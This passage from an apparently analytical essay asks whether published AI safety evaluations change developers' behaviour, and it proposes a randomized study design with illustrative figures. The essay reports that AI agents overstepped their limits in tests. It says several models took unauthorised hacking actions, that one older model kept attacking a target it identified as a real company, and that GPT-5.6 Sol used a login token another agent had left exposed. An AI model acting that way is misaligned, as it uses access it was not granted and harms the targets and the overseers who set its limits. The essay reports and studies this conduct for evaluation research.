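CAISI has tested open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although the company didn't request it. Such tests are useful for studying spillovers because the developer doesn't choose whether to be tested, so its willingness doesn't distort the comparison.

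A spillover would have to show up in models from companies that CAISI hadn't yet tested. If DeepSeek's next model resisted the attacks CAISI had used, that wouldn't count, because CAISI had already tested DeepSeek. Downloaded weights don't change, so researchers can still put the same questions to versions from before and after a CAISI report. They can't do this with most closed models once the developer has withdrawn the old version.

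A model released a month after a report probably finished most of its training beforehand, so any improvement would have another cause. A model released a year later could have changed because of the report, but it will also differ in many unrelated ways. A developer that gives its models away may also care little about a bad result from a foreign government. If so, we would learn little from a lack of change at DeepSeek about how a company that depends on subscriptions for revenue would respond.

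### Whether customers moved

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a customer leaving a developer. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract over the company's concern that the military might use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept. No test result prompted either decision, but both show that a very large and well-informed buyer can want fewer restrictions, like the buyers in the earlier example who switched to the permissive model.

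Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models, even though it had more reason than most to avoid OpenAI.

The developers are customers of Irregular, and they didn't publicly abandon it after a serious failure. Anthropic and OpenAI said they looked forward to working with it further, and Google helped change Irregular's procedures. Large customers can sometimes get a supplier to improve without leaving, because both sides know they could leave, but households that use a chatbot don't have that influence.

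### Other explanations

Developers may act at about the same time because something affects them all. The dates make some common causes more plausible than others.

Regulation doesn't explain why Anthropic began its search on 23 July. The European Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August, but Anthropic had known for a long time that they were coming. Regulation is a better explanation for the September pledges, because the Commission had sent formal questions about independent evaluation in late August.

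Staff pressure is also a more plausible explanation for events in the autumn than for those in July. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after one of its researchers had resigned over safety, though the order of events doesn't prove that the resignation led to the report.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used the same faulty test, which explains most of the disclosures linked to Irregular. The companies admitted to similar break-ins one after another, but that doesn't show that each was following the last. Journalists also influenced the timing, since Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after press reports. The number of disclosures would therefore partly depend on how good reporters' sources were.

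Technical progress shared across developers may explain improvements in the models. Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time it identified its target as a real company. One of Anthropic's internal research models also stopped once it identified its target as real, while the older Opus 4.7 carried on. Gemini and the research model stopped before they could have been trained on anything from the disclosures, and Gemini did so two months before OpenAI's announcement. If Google and Anthropic had first tested their models in August, an observer might have attributed this behaviour to the publicity.

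More capable models can also create new problems everywhere at once. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. All 19 unauthorised actions came from two of the seven models. This doesn't show that the makers of the other five had learned from anyone, because those five had only 44 runs between them and some may not have been capable of such an attack. The runs also weren't fully separate, since GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that an agent from another developer had left in public.

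### A study that could separate the explanations

The summer of 2026 is a poor natural experiment because Irregular warned its customers within days of each other. If the warnings had gone out months apart and in random order, researchers could have compared developers that already knew of the fault with those that didn't. Evaluators could arrange this when they publish test results.

Suppose evaluators find twelve weaknesses in the models they test. They tell the affected developers immediately, so that those models can be fixed, but publish each weakness in a randomly chosen month. Every month, another team tests for all twelve weaknesses in the public models of ten developers whose models the evaluators didn't test. This team keeps its questions and results secret until the study ends, so the developers can't train on them and their customers can't react to them.

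The results might look like this:

| Dangerous answers from untested developers' models | Before publication | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a published weakness | 40% | 22% | −18 points |
| Questions about weaknesses awaiting publication | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

Better training methods, a new law or worried staff should reduce dangerous answers of both kinds, so they would account for 10 points. The other 8 points are the estimated effect of publication. This estimate can be checked against the months before publication, when the two rates should move together. If dangerous answers involving the published weakness were already falling faster then, something other than publication was reducing them.

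This comparison would miss part of the effect of fearing a test. A developer that expects to be tested might work on all twelve weaknesses, and the calculation would subtract that improvement as if it were ordinary progress. To measure this effect, evaluators could tell five of the ten developers, chosen at random, that they may be tested next year. The team would then compare the two groups on dangers that evaluators examine, such as help with hacking, and on faults they ignore, such as inventing a shop's refund policy. If the warned developers improved only on the dangers that evaluators examine, fear of the test would be the likely reason.

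Evaluators could also send technical details of each weakness privately to a random half of the developers. If only those developers fixed it, the others probably lacked the information. If both halves fixed it equally often, the public report gave developers enough information. Large buyers' contracts would show whether customers influenced the fixes.

The small number of developers makes it hard to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose each developer's change typically differs from the average by 15 points for reasons specific to that developer. With ten developers and one published weakness, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is 4.7 points, so an effect of 8 points could easily be luck. With twelve weaknesses, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points if developers respond to each one independently. The responses won't be fully independent, because one new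 model can change the answers to all twelve sets of questions, so the real standard error would be between these two figures.

Evaluators also couldn't responsibly delay a warning about a weakness that helps people make a pathogen. They would have to immediately warn every developer that might be affected and leave that weakness out of the lottery. The study would therefore cover milder weaknesses, which developers have less reason to fix, and could underestimate how strongly developers respond to the most serious ones.
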